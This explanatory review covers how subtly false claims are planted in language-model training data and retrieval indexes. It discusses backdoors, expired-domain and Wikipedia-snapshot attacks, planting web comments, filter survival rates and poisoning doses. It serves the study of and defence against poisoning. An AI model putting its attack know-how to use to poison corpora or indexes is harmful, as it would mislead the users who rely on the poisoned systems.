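# Detecting subtly false claims planted in the text that language models learn from

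## Planted false claims and the routes by which models learn them

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI search tools, get their facts from text that people wrote. Anyone who can add to that text can try to add a false claim, which a model may later repeat. Security researchers call this data poisoning when it is deliberate. Much of their work concerns poisoned text that looks odd, such as a secret code phrase or a string of gibberish. A fluent, plausible false claim gives defenders much less to look for.

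The Australian bushfires of 2019–20 produced a good example. On 6 January 2020 the New South Wales police announced that since 8 November they had taken legal action, which ranged from cautions to criminal charges, against 183 people, 40 of them juveniles, for 205 bushfire-related offences. The announcement, reprinted in The Beagle's *Police take legal action against more than 180 people so far* (2020), included a partial breakdown: police had charged 24 people for allegedly lighting fires deliberately, and had taken legal action against 53 for allegedly ignoring a total fire ban and 47 for allegedly dropping a lit cigarette or match. CNN (2020) reported the same numbers.

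*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) quotes Facebook posts from that month that put the number of arsonists arrested in New South Wales at 183 and credited police there with "over 180 arrests" for arson. The posts differ from the police sentence about the 24 in one number and one legal term. They differ from the sentence about the 183 only in the legal term, because they describe people facing some kind of legal action as arsonists under arrest. The state, the police force and the fire season are all correct, and 183 is a real police figure.

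The claim spread well beyond Facebook. AAP FactCheck's *Are arson figures on social media a bushfire beat-up?* (2021), first published in January 2020, connects it to a News Corp headline, "Arson arrest toll soars", and a tweet by Donald Trump Jr. AAP FactCheck rated "183 people get arrested for starting fires" false, noting that one of the fire-ban cases involved a man who had allegedly been cooking food in scrubland. FactCheck.org's *Setting the Record Straight on Climate Change and Arson in Australia’s Bushfires* (2020) reports that The Australian had separately counted 183 arson arrests by adding up figures from five states over various parts of 2019, so two different totals of 183 were circulating. A PragerU video with two million views combined the newspaper's number with the police's start date.

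### What makes a falsehood semantically clean

A planted claim is a specific false statement that someone has deliberately put into text that a model will learn from or retrieve. It is a semantically clean falsehood if the text around it is fluent, on topic and free of trigger phrases, hidden instructions and odd formatting, so that the only thing wrong with the text is what it asserts. The Facebook posts were clean in this sense, though their writers were presumably addressing other Facebook users. Their claim became a planted one when Tian and Rizoiu trained models on the posts to see what the models would repeat. A poisoned document is one that contains a planted claim or any other text inserted to change a model's behaviour.

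A backdoor is a trained behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the prompt. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tried three backdoors, one of which made models produce gibberish whenever a certain string was present. When the string was absent, the researchers could not tell the output from that of an unpoisoned model. They also tried what they call belief manipulation, which pushes a model to favour one product over another or to make a factual mistake, such as saying the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. This needed no trigger, so it could affect any user who asked about the topic.

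A tester who doesn't know the trigger will probably miss a backdoor, but a text filter has some chance of catching the documents that taught it, because they share a string. Documents that teach a clean falsehood share no such string, though anyone who asks the model the right question may get the wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues' false claims were not fully clean, since they were laid out as chat transcripts. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) consider that format easy to identify and tested plainer ones.

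Prompt injection depends on an instruction to the model. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines it as an attack that exploits the way an application combines untrusted text with a prompt written by someone more trusted. In the indirect form, the attacker puts the instruction in a web page or file that the system will fetch. A clean falsehood contains no instruction, so a filter that removes instructions does not remove it. The system then repeats the falsehood because it was designed to report what its sources contain.

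An honest error can be word for word the same as a planted claim. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines misinformation as false or misleading information regardless of intent. A detector that has only the text can at best identify misinformation in this sense, without determining whether it was planted. Someone who misread "legal action against 183 people" and posted in good faith would have written the same sentence as a propagandist. Other evidence may reveal intent, such as who published the claim and how many accounts repeated it.

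Sources can also disagree because a fact is outdated or an opinion is disputed, and these cases call for different responses than misinformation does. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan et al., 2025) sorts the possible relations between search results into five types. Two are harmless because the results either agree or differ but can all be right. In the other three, a system should prefer the newest source when a fact is outdated, present the competing views neutrally when an opinion is disputed, and ignore the unreliable source when there is misinformation. For example, a December 2019 article with a lower count of people charged would be outdated, though accurate when it appeared. Whether 21 years is a fitting maximum sentence for recklessly starting a bushfire is a matter of opinion.

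These distinctions can be hard to apply. In *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested a range of models on Cattan and colleagues' annotated search queries. The most accurate, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, picked the right type for 70.0% of them. Only 5 of the 458 queries in the full set are labeled as misinformation, so the overall score mostly reflects accuracy on the other types.

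### How text gets into a model

Models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model is trained to predict each next token in a corpus (a collection of documents). Each prediction error slightly adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. Pretraining corpora contain trillions of tokens, mostly from the web, which is too much text for people to check.

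Researchers measure the dose of poison in documents, in tokens or as a share of all tokens, and these units are easy to confuse. The main dose in Zhang and colleagues' experiments was 0.1%, which would be a billion tokens in a corpus of a trillion.

Continued pretraining trains an existing model on new documents with the same prediction exercise, usually to update it or teach it a specialist field. Fine-tuning adapts a model to particular tasks, often using example questions with good answers. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into a chatbot. They often check fine-tuning data by hand, so Zhang and colleagues consider pretraining data the more practical target for an outsider.

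In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system searches an index of documents when a question comes in and places the best matches in the model's input, and the model writes an answer from them. This doesn't change the model's weights. NIST points out that an operator can therefore change what the system can answer without retraining. Anyone else who can get a document into the index can do the same.

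Graf and colleagues describe the stages a planted claim must pass through to reach pretraining data. Somebody must be able to put the claim on a web page. A crawler, the software that copies web pages in bulk, must save the page, and the program that strips out menus and other clutter must keep the passage. The document must then pass the developer's filters for language, quality and duplication. None of the filters Graf and colleagues describe tests whether a statement is true. A planted claim can reach a RAG answer in fewer steps, because the document only has to be in the index and rank high enough for the question.

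How long the claim lasts also depends on the route. An operator who finds a poisoned document in an index can delete it, and the next answer won't draw on it. A model's weights contain no document to delete, and Graf and colleagues warn that repair may mean retraining the model from scratch. Correcting the original page does little for a model that has already been trained on it. The Australian later amended its story to explain that its figure covered arrests since the start of 2019. A search index would pick up that change the next time it fetched the page, but a model trained on the earlier version would keep whatever it had learned, and so would any later model trained on a stored copy of that version.

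### Measuring what a model believes

Researchers in this field speak of a model's beliefs. Here, "belief" means a measured tendency to treat a statement as true and implies nothing about what the model experiences.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether the word "belief" is useful even in that modest sense. They took 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. For every case they gave a model 16 questions or decisions, inferred a single number (the "belief") from some of its responses, and used that number to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time. Weaker models scored much lower. The study did not involve planted claims, but its results should prompt caution about poisoning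 experiments on small models, where the answer to one question may poorly predict the answer to another.

The cheapest way to measure belief is to compare the probabilities that a model assigns to two answers. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, use the difference

ΔLL = log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)

where x is the question, y⁺ the true answer and y⁻ the false one. One of their questions is the capital of France, with Paris against Marseille. Suppose a model gives Paris a probability of 0.60 and Marseille 0.15. The difference is log 4, or about 1.39, and a positive number means that the model prefers the truth. If further training moves the probabilities to 0.20 and 0.40, the difference becomes −0.69 and the researchers count the belief as flipped.

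This method detects small shifts that don't appear in the model's visible answers. But it compares only two named options, and a model might give both a low probability and write something else. Longer options also tend to score lower, because each extra token multiplies the total by another probability below one. Tian and Rizoiu average over tokens in their direct questions for this reason. They still found models that wrote the false capital in a free answer even though the true capital had scored higher in the comparison.

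Grading free answers is closer to what a user would see. Churina and colleagues sort these answers into correct, poisoned and ambiguous. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a second language model to judge whether each answer fits the true or the false version, and discards the ambiguous ones. Discarding them can change the measured falsehood rate considerably. If 40 of 100 answers repeat the falsehood, 30 give the truth and 30 are ambiguous, the rate is 40% with the ambiguous answers included and 57% without them. The attack success rate, which is the share of targeted questions on which a system gives the attacker's chosen answer, can also depend on whether ambiguous answers are counted.

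A model might also recite a claim without using it. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on the false claim that cakes usually bake at 450°F (the true figure is 350°F). They then asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance costs, all tasks in which the temperature mattered only indirectly. In other tests, they argued against their models' false claims over several rounds and checked whether the models' internal activity for those claims resembled their activity for true statements. These tests take more work than asking a direct question, but they come closer to measuring the harm that a planted claim could do.

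### Checks and how to score them

A grounding check tests whether a trusted reference supports a claim. A source-reputation signal indicates how far to trust a text based on who published it. A consistency check tests whether documents agree about a claim.

Three numbers describe how well any such check works on a set of documents. Sensitivity is the share of poisoned documents it flags. The false alarm rate is the share of clean documents it flags. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are poisoned. A crude search for "183" in the bushfire case would do badly on all three, because it would miss a post with the phrase "over 180 arrests" and flag the police announcement, the CNN report and the fact-checkers' rebuttals.

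Precision depends heavily on how rare the poison is. If s is the sensitivity, f the false alarm rate and π the share of documents that are poisoned, then

precision = sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π))

A check with a sensitivity of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1% would be very good for a task this subtle. In a training corpus of a million documents, 100 of them poisoned, it would flag 90 poisoned documents and 9,999 clean ones, so its precision would be below 1%. On search results where one document in ten is poisoned, its precision would be about 91%. A check that is too imprecise for cleaning a pretraining corpus might therefore still be worth running on the handful of documents behind a single answer, provided its error rates are no worse there.

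This section first covers measurements of the pipelines that collect training data, then controlled experiments in which researchers planted claims and recorded the effect. It then covers tests of detectors and, finally, audits of chatbots and search assistants that the public uses.

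## Measurements of how much false text survives data collection

A planted claim can affect a model's training only if it gets into the corpus. Several studies have tracked text from web pages through crawling and filtering to measure how often it reaches the corpus, but they did not examine how it would affect a model.

### Expired domains and timed edits

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) begins with image datasets, which publishers often release only as a list of web addresses with captions. Each user downloads whatever is at those addresses at the time. If a domain's registration lapses, someone else can buy the domain and put up different images. In the ten datasets first studied, between 0.29% and 6.48% of the images were on expired domains, and the oldest datasets were the most exposed. For $60 a year, a buyer could have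 controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, which has about 400 million images. The researchers bought a few of the domains, logged the requests, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. They found no sign that anyone had poisoned the datasets this way.

The captions stay fixed in the list, so this attack is a poor way to plant a false sentence. Carlini and colleagues' second attack targets text. Wikipedia's editors revert most vandalism quickly, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, which preserve whatever each article contained when it was copied. Using public edit records, the researchers estimated that a malicious edit made shortly before the copying would still be there in 6.5% of English articles and between 0.95% and 25.3% of articles in other languages. They made no edits themselves, and they expect that bans and limits on editing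 would keep a real attacker well below these figures. But the calculation is based on how long edits lasted before somebody reverted them, so it doesn't account for a plausible wrong date that no editor noticed, which would stay in every later snapshot no matter when it was added.

Two of the ten datasets already came with cryptographic hashes, which are fingerprints that let a downloader discard any image that has changed. Publishers added hashes to six more after the researchers alerted them, but three newer datasets appeared without them. Hashes also cause downloaders to discard usable images, because harmless changes such as resizing break the match. Of 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues recommended copying articles in random order or holding each snapshot back while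 editors correct it. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs the site, acknowledged the problem, but Carlini and colleagues did not report any change to the snapshots.

A hash also can't detect false text that was already on a page when the dataset's publisher first listed it. Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages behind most open training corpora, is even harder to protect because it has no trusted original version for comparison and no editor to catch bad changes.

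### From a web comment to a training corpus

Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus used to train the openly documented Olmo 3 models. Graf and colleagues therefore looked at the wider web, and particularly at comment sections, where people can add text to pages they don't own. Their method, HalfLife, estimates the chance that a planted comment reaches the corpus:

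P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

Each probability after the first assumes that the comment passed the previous stage.

For the first, the researchers searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl for signs of comment software and found them on 3.4%. For the second, they took stored copies of such pages, replaced the comments with poisoned ones averaging 37.5 words, and ran the program that extracts plain text. It kept 71.9% of the comments. They then applied Dolma 3's filters in order. The pages passed the heuristic rules 28.8% of the time, the language filter 40.4% of the time and the quality filter 47.1% of the time, which multiplies out to 5.5%. Removing duplicates made no difference. The result is

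0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

The paper's introduction gives 0.15% instead, without explaining the difference.

At a success rate of 0.13%, someone who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the corpus would have to try to plant a comment on about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues use 250 because an earlier experiment installed a backdoor with that many. Most attempts would fail immediately because only about 6,500 of the pages would have comments. About 4,600 would still contain the planted comment after text extraction, and roughly 250 of those would pass the filters.

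These figures are probably too high for a real campaign. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live websites, so their estimate doesn't account for moderators and spam filters. It also counts every page with comment software as open to an attacker, but in their breakdown only about 23% of such pages accepted comments without an account. Counting only those would lower the estimate from 0.13% to about 0.03%. The researchers point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, but an attacker would have to try every page in the crawl to reach it.

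Advertisements proved an ineffective way to plant text in training data. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in over a million advertising slots in Common Crawl, and 92.9% of the slots were empty placeholders. Advertisements normally load only when a browser runs the page's code, which Common Crawl's crawler doesn't do. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most advertisements appeared, but inside separate frames that text extraction doesn't reach. The little text outside the frames consisted of Google's automatic topic links and stray code. This protection is a side effect of how advertising networks deliver their material, and it doesn't extend to sponsored articles, which the study left out.

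*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines tools that opponents of AI have deployed online to spoil training data. One, Poison Fountain, serves crawlers fluent text and computer code with deliberate errors. Another, Nepenthes, traps them in an endless maze of pages of nearly meaningless sentences. Common Crawl's archives for January to June 2026 held 564 distinct documents from three sites running such tools, but only 14 came from Poison Fountain. The researchers also searched part of FineWeb, a widely used training corpus, and found one Nepenthes page among more than 443 million documents. That page shows that nearly meaningless text can get into a training corpus, but Poison Fountain was too new to be in FineWeb, so the search doesn't give a survival rate for fluent false text.

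### What the filters measure

Heuristic filters apply simple rules about form. Dolma 3's rules check document length, word length, the proportion of symbols and the amount of repetition, and block listed web addresses. The language filter estimates the probability that a page is in English and checks for common words such as "the".

Quality filters may keep false text because they score pages by their resemblance to a small set of good documents. In the usual method, described in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), developers train a classifier to tell that set from ordinary web text, score every page with it, and keep the top fraction. For one popular classifier, according to *GneissWeb* (2025), the good set combines example instructions and responses with highly rated posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. An explanation that is clear and confident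 but wrong would resemble that set too.

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a filter that removes exact copies of documents by comparing a hash of each document's text. If the same false comment appears under two different articles, the filter keeps both copies because the documents' full texts differ.

None of these filters checks whether a statement is true. They could still catch false text indirectly if it tended to be badly written, but the evidence that it does is weak. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) tested a reconstruction of the quality filter for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on about 17,600 news articles. It found no significant difference in scores between outlets that fact-checkers rated reliable and those they rated unreliable. Subject matter had a large effect on scores. Among opinion pieces in American school newspapers, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential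 election scored about 35 percentage points higher than those about food.

HalfLife reports a similar result for comments. The filters passed 5.5% of pages with planted comments and 7.2% of pages with their original comments, a difference that Graf and colleagues don't consider significant. The filters score whole pages, so a short comment has little effect on a long article's score. A page with a test comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia passed with a quality score almost 300 times the threshold for its topic. Using a language model to revise the comments over several rounds didn't significantly improve their survival, perhaps because the rest of the page mattered more.

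Zhang, Jiang and colleagues checked 322 documents from Poison Fountain by hand and found invented facts, faulty logic or misused programming tools in 68%. Poison Fountain's code passed the training-data filters of StarCoder2, a family of open models for writing code, 93.6% of the time, compared with 95.0% for ordinary code from GitHub. Among the checked code documents, 66.5% were defective before filtering and 65.2% afterwards.

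Results for its prose varied enormously between three published pipelines:

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain prose | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Unfiltered web pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

A smaller share of the web pages than of the poison passed the FineWeb and C4 filters, partly because only 28.1% of the pages were in English. A rule requiring most words to contain a letter accounted for most of the poison that was removed. That rule removed genuine technical documentation at an even higher rate, so its removals had little to do with the errors. The quality classifier used for DCLM-Baseline, applied on its own, scored 42.6% of the poisoned prose above its threshold, compared with 11.2% of real English web pages.

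One alternative to the filters is a language model that looks for errors. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues gave six models the same instructions as their human checkers. The models' agreement with the human verdicts ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The human checkers' agreement with each other was 0.92.

Some developers try to remove falsehoods. To keep Russian state propaganda out of a model for European languages, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026), in *TildeOpen LLM*, blocked websites known for spreading it, sorted the remaining Russian documents into 200 topics, and deleted topics whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues. Deleting those topics removed about 5% of the Russian documents. This filtering would presumably also have removed accurate reporting on the war in Ukraine, and it would have missed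 a false claim about medicine on an unlisted site.

The spread in the table is a good reason not to apply HalfLife's 0.13% to other models. Graf and colleagues tested one open pipeline, and the large laboratories don't publish theirs in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the test. The pipeline partially described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) differs greatly from the open one. It draws on commercial crawls as well as Common Crawl, extracts text with a proprietary program, and filters different kinds of content separately. Any of those choices could raise or lower the number of comments that survive.

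### Rewriting the corpus

Developers sometimes have a language model rephrase web pages before training, to get cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues tested whether this also removes poison. They took pages that still contained a planted comment after filtering and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

Crude poison almost disappeared, with strings of random characters surviving in 1.2% of documents and text that repeated a question word for word surviving in 1.0%. In poison meant to make a model answer dangerous requests, the trigger survived in 6.7% of documents, but the harmful answer survived in 70.0%. Claims that one company or product was better than another survived in 65.3%.

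Two-thirds of the claims survived paraphrasing. Because a paraphrase is supposed to preserve meaning, the loss of the other third is more surprising. Rewriting might even help a subtly false claim by turning a clumsy comment into encyclopedic prose. Only 34.3% of the documents kept both the claim and its original question-and-answer layout, one of the few features a filter could have detected.

### Filtering as computing power grows

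Developers may also come to filter less. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models on a random sample of Common Crawl containing 670 million tokens and on five filtered versions of it, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the tokens. Filtering helped small models, but models with 330 million weights or more predicted test text best when trained on the whole sample, provided they went over it enough times. Even adding documents with their words in random order helped.

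The researchers extrapolate their results to a crawl of 240 trillion tokens and estimate that training on unfiltered text would beat using a standard set of filters at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is some 2,000 times their figure for the largest current training runs, so developers are unlikely to stop filtering soon. The experiments measured how well models predict text, not whether their answers are true.

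Mohri and colleagues make an exception for false statements. They expect that a model trained on enough copies of "The capital of France is Copenhagen" would learn the wrong capital, though they didn't run that experiment. But they argue that such text is rare. They searched Common Crawl for documents related to exam questions in four subjects and had a language model classify them. In astronomy, for example, an average of 2.03 documents supported the correct answer and 0.14 contradicted it. This is useful evidence about accidental errors on textbook topics, but it is much less reassuring about deliberate ones, because an attacker can choose a subject on which little has been written.

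They also offer a simple model of when a filter helps. Suppose a trained model gives the right answer with probability p, equal to the share of relevant training text that supports it. Let r be the rate at which wrong text passes the filter, divided by the rate for right text. After filtering, the probability becomes

p′ = p / (p + (1 − p)r)

The filter helps only if r is below 1, meaning that it passes wrong text less often than right text. The StarCoder2 figures imply an r of about 0.94 for defective code. If p is 90%, a filter with that r would raise it to about 90.5%, while a filter with an r of 0.1 would raise it to almost 99%. Removing today's filters would therefore lose little protection against wrong text.

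Removing the filters would let in many more poisoned documents. HalfLife's estimate of the share of poisoning attempts that succeed rises from 0.13% to 2.4% without them, so an attacker would need about 10,000 attempts to place 250 documents instead of 190,000. More ordinary documents would also get in, so the poisoned share of the corpus might barely change. The added harm to the model would depend on whether the number of poisoned documents or their share matters more in training.

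## Experiments that pretrain models from scratch on poisoned data

To find out whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the corpus matters, researchers can add a known amount of poison to a corpus and train a new model on it. This is expensive, so they use models far smaller than commercial ones, and most experiments test only a few amounts of poison. The best-known result comes from an experiment on backdoors, which didn't involve false claims.

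### The 250-document result

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models with between 600 million (600M) and 13 billion (13B) weights. The standard amount of text was 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, or 260 billion tokens for the 13B models. They also trained the 600M and 2B models on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus.

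Each poisoned document consisted of an excerpt from an ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted to reproduce the gibberish backdoor that Zhang and colleagues had tried. They compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger on 300 prompts. Perplexity rises as text gets harder to predict, and they treated a rise of more than 50 as a sign of a working backdoor.

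The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard corpus for a 600M-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13B model, but the backdoor was no weaker at the smaller share.

In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues took a half-trained version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued training it on data that was 0.1% to 5% poison. This time the trigger was meant to make the model switch from English to German. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned documents the model had trained on. The model needed more of them when many fell in the same batch, the group of documents used for one update of the weights. The researchers suspect that learning a backdoor takes a certain number of separate updates.

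Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues didn't turn their pretrained models into chatbots, so nobody knows whether 250 documents would be enough to affect a finished product.

### Converting between counts and shares

Most other studies give the dose as a share of all tokens. The conversion is

number of documents = share × tokens in the corpus ÷ tokens per document

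If 0.001% of a corpus is poisoned and each poisoned document has 500 tokens, a corpus of 100 billion tokens contains one million poisoned tokens, or 2,000 documents. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens, about what Meta used for Llama 3, contains 150 million, or 300,000 documents. A fixed set of 250 such documents contains 125,000 tokens whatever the size of the corpus.

| Tokens in corpus | Documents that make up 0.001% | Share that 250 documents make up |
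|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 2,000 | 0.000125% |
| 2 trillion | 40,000 | 0.00000625% |
| 15 trillion | 300,000 | 0.00000083% |

An attack that must poison a constant share of the corpus gets harder as corpora grow. For the largest corpus in the table, it takes 300,000 documents, 1,200 times as many as an attack that needs only 250. At the success rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for web comments, placing 300,000 documents would take about 230 million attempts, compared with about 190,000 for 250 documents. Souly and colleagues argue that if a constant number of documents is enough, growth helps the attacker, because a bigger corpus draws on more places where someone could plant text.

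### Competition from true documents

The trigger in a backdoor experiment hardly ever appears in clean text, so the poisoned documents are almost the only examples of what follows it, even when more clean text is added. But when a false claim is about a familiar subject, the corpus also contains documents that state the truth, and a bigger corpus usually contains more of them.

Suppose that a corpus contains f planted documents and t true ones on the same question, and that it then grows by a factor of k while the number of planted documents stays the same. The planted share of the relevant text becomes

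q = f / (f + kt)

No true documents contain the trigger, so the planted share is 100% at any corpus size. For a false claim with 250 planted documents and 500 true ones in a corpus of 100 billion tokens, the planted share is one third. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens with the same mix of subjects would contain 75,000 true documents, and the planted share would fall to 0.3%. Bringing it back to one third would take 37,500 planted documents. The 250-document result therefore can't be assumed to apply to well-known facts. It might apply better to claims about subjects that almost nobody has written about.

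This reasoning assumes that a model's answers follow the balance of the text. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested a version of that assumption by training small models from scratch on maths problems. Every problem in the main experiments appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one corpus the wrong solutions contained random errors. In another, a single false rule produced all the wrong solutions to each type of problem. Krestnikov then measured

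share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(false))

where the sum covers every wrong solution that the error generator could have written. A model that merely reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%.

The largest of the main models, with 86M weights, preferred the correct solution in 59.0% of comparisons with random errors and 48.8% of comparisons with errors that followed a false rule. Larger models, up to 3.08B, scored about 55 to 57% against random errors and about 50% against a false rule. The models therefore slightly preferred correct solutions to random errors, but not to errors that followed a consistent false rule. The one exception was a false rule of a different design, against which the 86M model scored 55.6%. When the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, the models preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons, and when it supplied 80%, they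 did so in 90%.

The formula adds up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions because comparing the correct solution with only one of them can be misleading. If a model gives the correct solution a 50% probability and divides the rest evenly among ten wrong ones, the correct solution is ten times as likely as each wrong one, but the model is right only half the time. In the 86M models trained on random errors, the correct solution won 87.4% of such pairwise comparisons.

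A planted claim that many documents repeat resembles the consistent rule, whereas honest mistakes tend to be scattered. Krestnikov got a similar result with Wikipedia paragraphs after swapping names consistently, so that Japan replaced France everywhere. Models trained on an even mix of original and altered paragraphs preferred the original in slightly under half of comparisons. But someone who plants a single false claim on the web leaves the related text unchanged. Articles about the French government in Paris would still support the true capital, which may give the truth an advantage that these experiments didn't capture.

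### How facts accumulate and fade

Models also forget during pretraining. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) inserted new facts into the training text of OLMo, an earlier version of the Olmo models. Each time a model trained on a fact, it immediately gave the right words a higher probability, then lost some of that gain as it trained on other text. It learned the fact through many such small gains. The gains were largest when the test repeated the original wording, smaller when it rephrased the fact, and smallest when the answer required combining facts.

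The spacing between copies should therefore matter. As a rough model, suppose that each copy adds an amount a to the model's score for the fact, and that a fraction r of the score remains when the next copy arrives. After many copies, the score just after each one approaches

a / (1 − r)

If r is 0.8, the score approaches 5a. If the same number of copies is spread through a corpus five times as large, the gaps between copies become five times as long, r falls to 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, and the score approaches only 1.5a. So dilution can weaken a fact even when no other document contradicts it.

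Studies of ordinary pretraining agree that a fact's frequency matters but differ on how much it explains. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that how often a fact appears strongly predicts whether the model can recall it, and that this link emerges early in training. *LMEnt* (2025) finds that frequency alone doesn't determine which facts a model learns and forgets. Other possible factors include when a fact first appears and how the text refers to the people or things involved.

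Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, came closest to testing whether the number of copies needed to teach a model a fact stays constant as the corpus grows. They inserted invented biographies, book passages, test questions and other texts into a corpus, with between 1 and 256 copies of each. They then trained models on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, with the same insertions in both. On nearly every test, the 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less than the one trained on 100 billion, given the same number of copies. There were no other documents about the invented people, so competing information can't explain why the model trained on the larger corpus memorised less about them.

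This seems to conflict with the 250-document result. Part of the explanation may be that Souly and colleagues mostly enlarged the model along with the corpus. In the Hubble tests, the 8B model memorised texts from fewer copies than the 1B model did, so a larger model could offset a larger corpus. That can't be the whole explanation, because the backdoor also worked about equally well when Souly and colleagues varied the amount of text for a model of fixed size. A backdoor may also be easier to retain, since ordinary text almost never contains the trigger and training on it therefore does little to weaken the response.

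Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test for falsehoods, by adding a fixed number of documents that contradict a well-known fact to corpora of several sizes. The Hubble results suggest that the number of documents required would rise with the size of the corpus if the model stayed the same size, but they don't show what would happen if the model grew too.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues also varied when they inserted the text, using 1B models and 100 billion tokens. The finished model hadn't memorised the text if all the copies came in the first quarter of training, but if they came in the last quarter, it memorised more than a model trained on copies spread throughout. The researchers therefore suggest placing sensitive text early in training. Putting the least trusted web text first might also weaken planted claims, though they didn't test this on falsehoods.

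The number of copies a model needs also depends on the prompt. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised scores on PopQA, a set of factual questions. With 16 copies of a biography, the 8B model almost always supplied a missing detail when the prompt contained the rest of the biography, but it did much worse when the prompt gave only the person's name. Another 8B model, trained on paraphrases instead of exact copies, did better with only the name when each biography appeared many times.

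Adding more documents per false fact eventually has little effect, at least when further training an existing model. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained an existing 8B model on false facts and found a belief rate of 0.08 with one document per fact, 0.28 with 100 and 0.32 with 500.

### False comparisons at 0.1% of tokens

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues planted false claims in pretraining data at a very high dose. They trained models of five sizes, from 604M to 7B, on 100 billion tokens each, including 100 million tokens (0.1%) of poison. The poison for belief manipulation covered 50 product comparisons and 50 factual errors, such as Mont Blanc being taller than Mount Everest or a hippopotamus being heavier than an elephant. The researchers wrote 50 questions for each comparison with the help of a language model, then used 40 in the poison and 10 in the test.

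The poison amounted to at least 25,000 tokens for each training question. Each exchange was a few sentences long, so the models must have trained on it hundreds of times. They also trained on at least a million tokens of poison about each comparison. The experiment therefore shows that planted claims can outweigh true text when they are plentiful, but not how few would be enough.

The researchers then turned the models into chatbots by training them first on examples of good answers and then to favour better answers over worse ones. The poisoned models still preferred the planted answers more often than clean models did, for both products and facts. When the researchers asked a 7B chatbot whether Texas is larger than California, it answered no and gave made-up areas for both states.

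Zhang and colleagues also reported that poisoning just 0.001% of tokens, or one million tokens in this corpus, had an effect that survived the chatbot training, but only for the backdoor that produces gibberish. They tested false claims only at 0.1%.

### Brand preferences at lower doses

Graf and colleagues planted preferences between rival companies in pretraining data. They trained models of five sizes, from 65M to 1.3B parameters, on about 40 tokens of web text per parameter. Each poisoned model was trained on claims that one company is better than its rival: Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. The poison was a set of 40 handwritten questions with answers, repeated throughout training, that made up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the tokens.

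The researchers tested each model with 20 further questions about the same rivals. They compared the probabilities of two answers, one favouring the promoted company and the other identical except that the names were swapped. In a clean 1.3B model, the answer favouring the promoted company was more probable 52.5% of the time. Poison at 0.001% raised that figure by 11.2 percentage points, while 0.01% raised it by 18.7 and 0.1% by 19.0.

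Much of this disappeared after instruction tuning (fine-tuning on example requests and responses), which used no poisoned data. The three shifts fell to 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points. A hundredfold increase in the dose made no clear difference after tuning. With only 20 test questions per pair of rivals, such small shifts could be partly noise.

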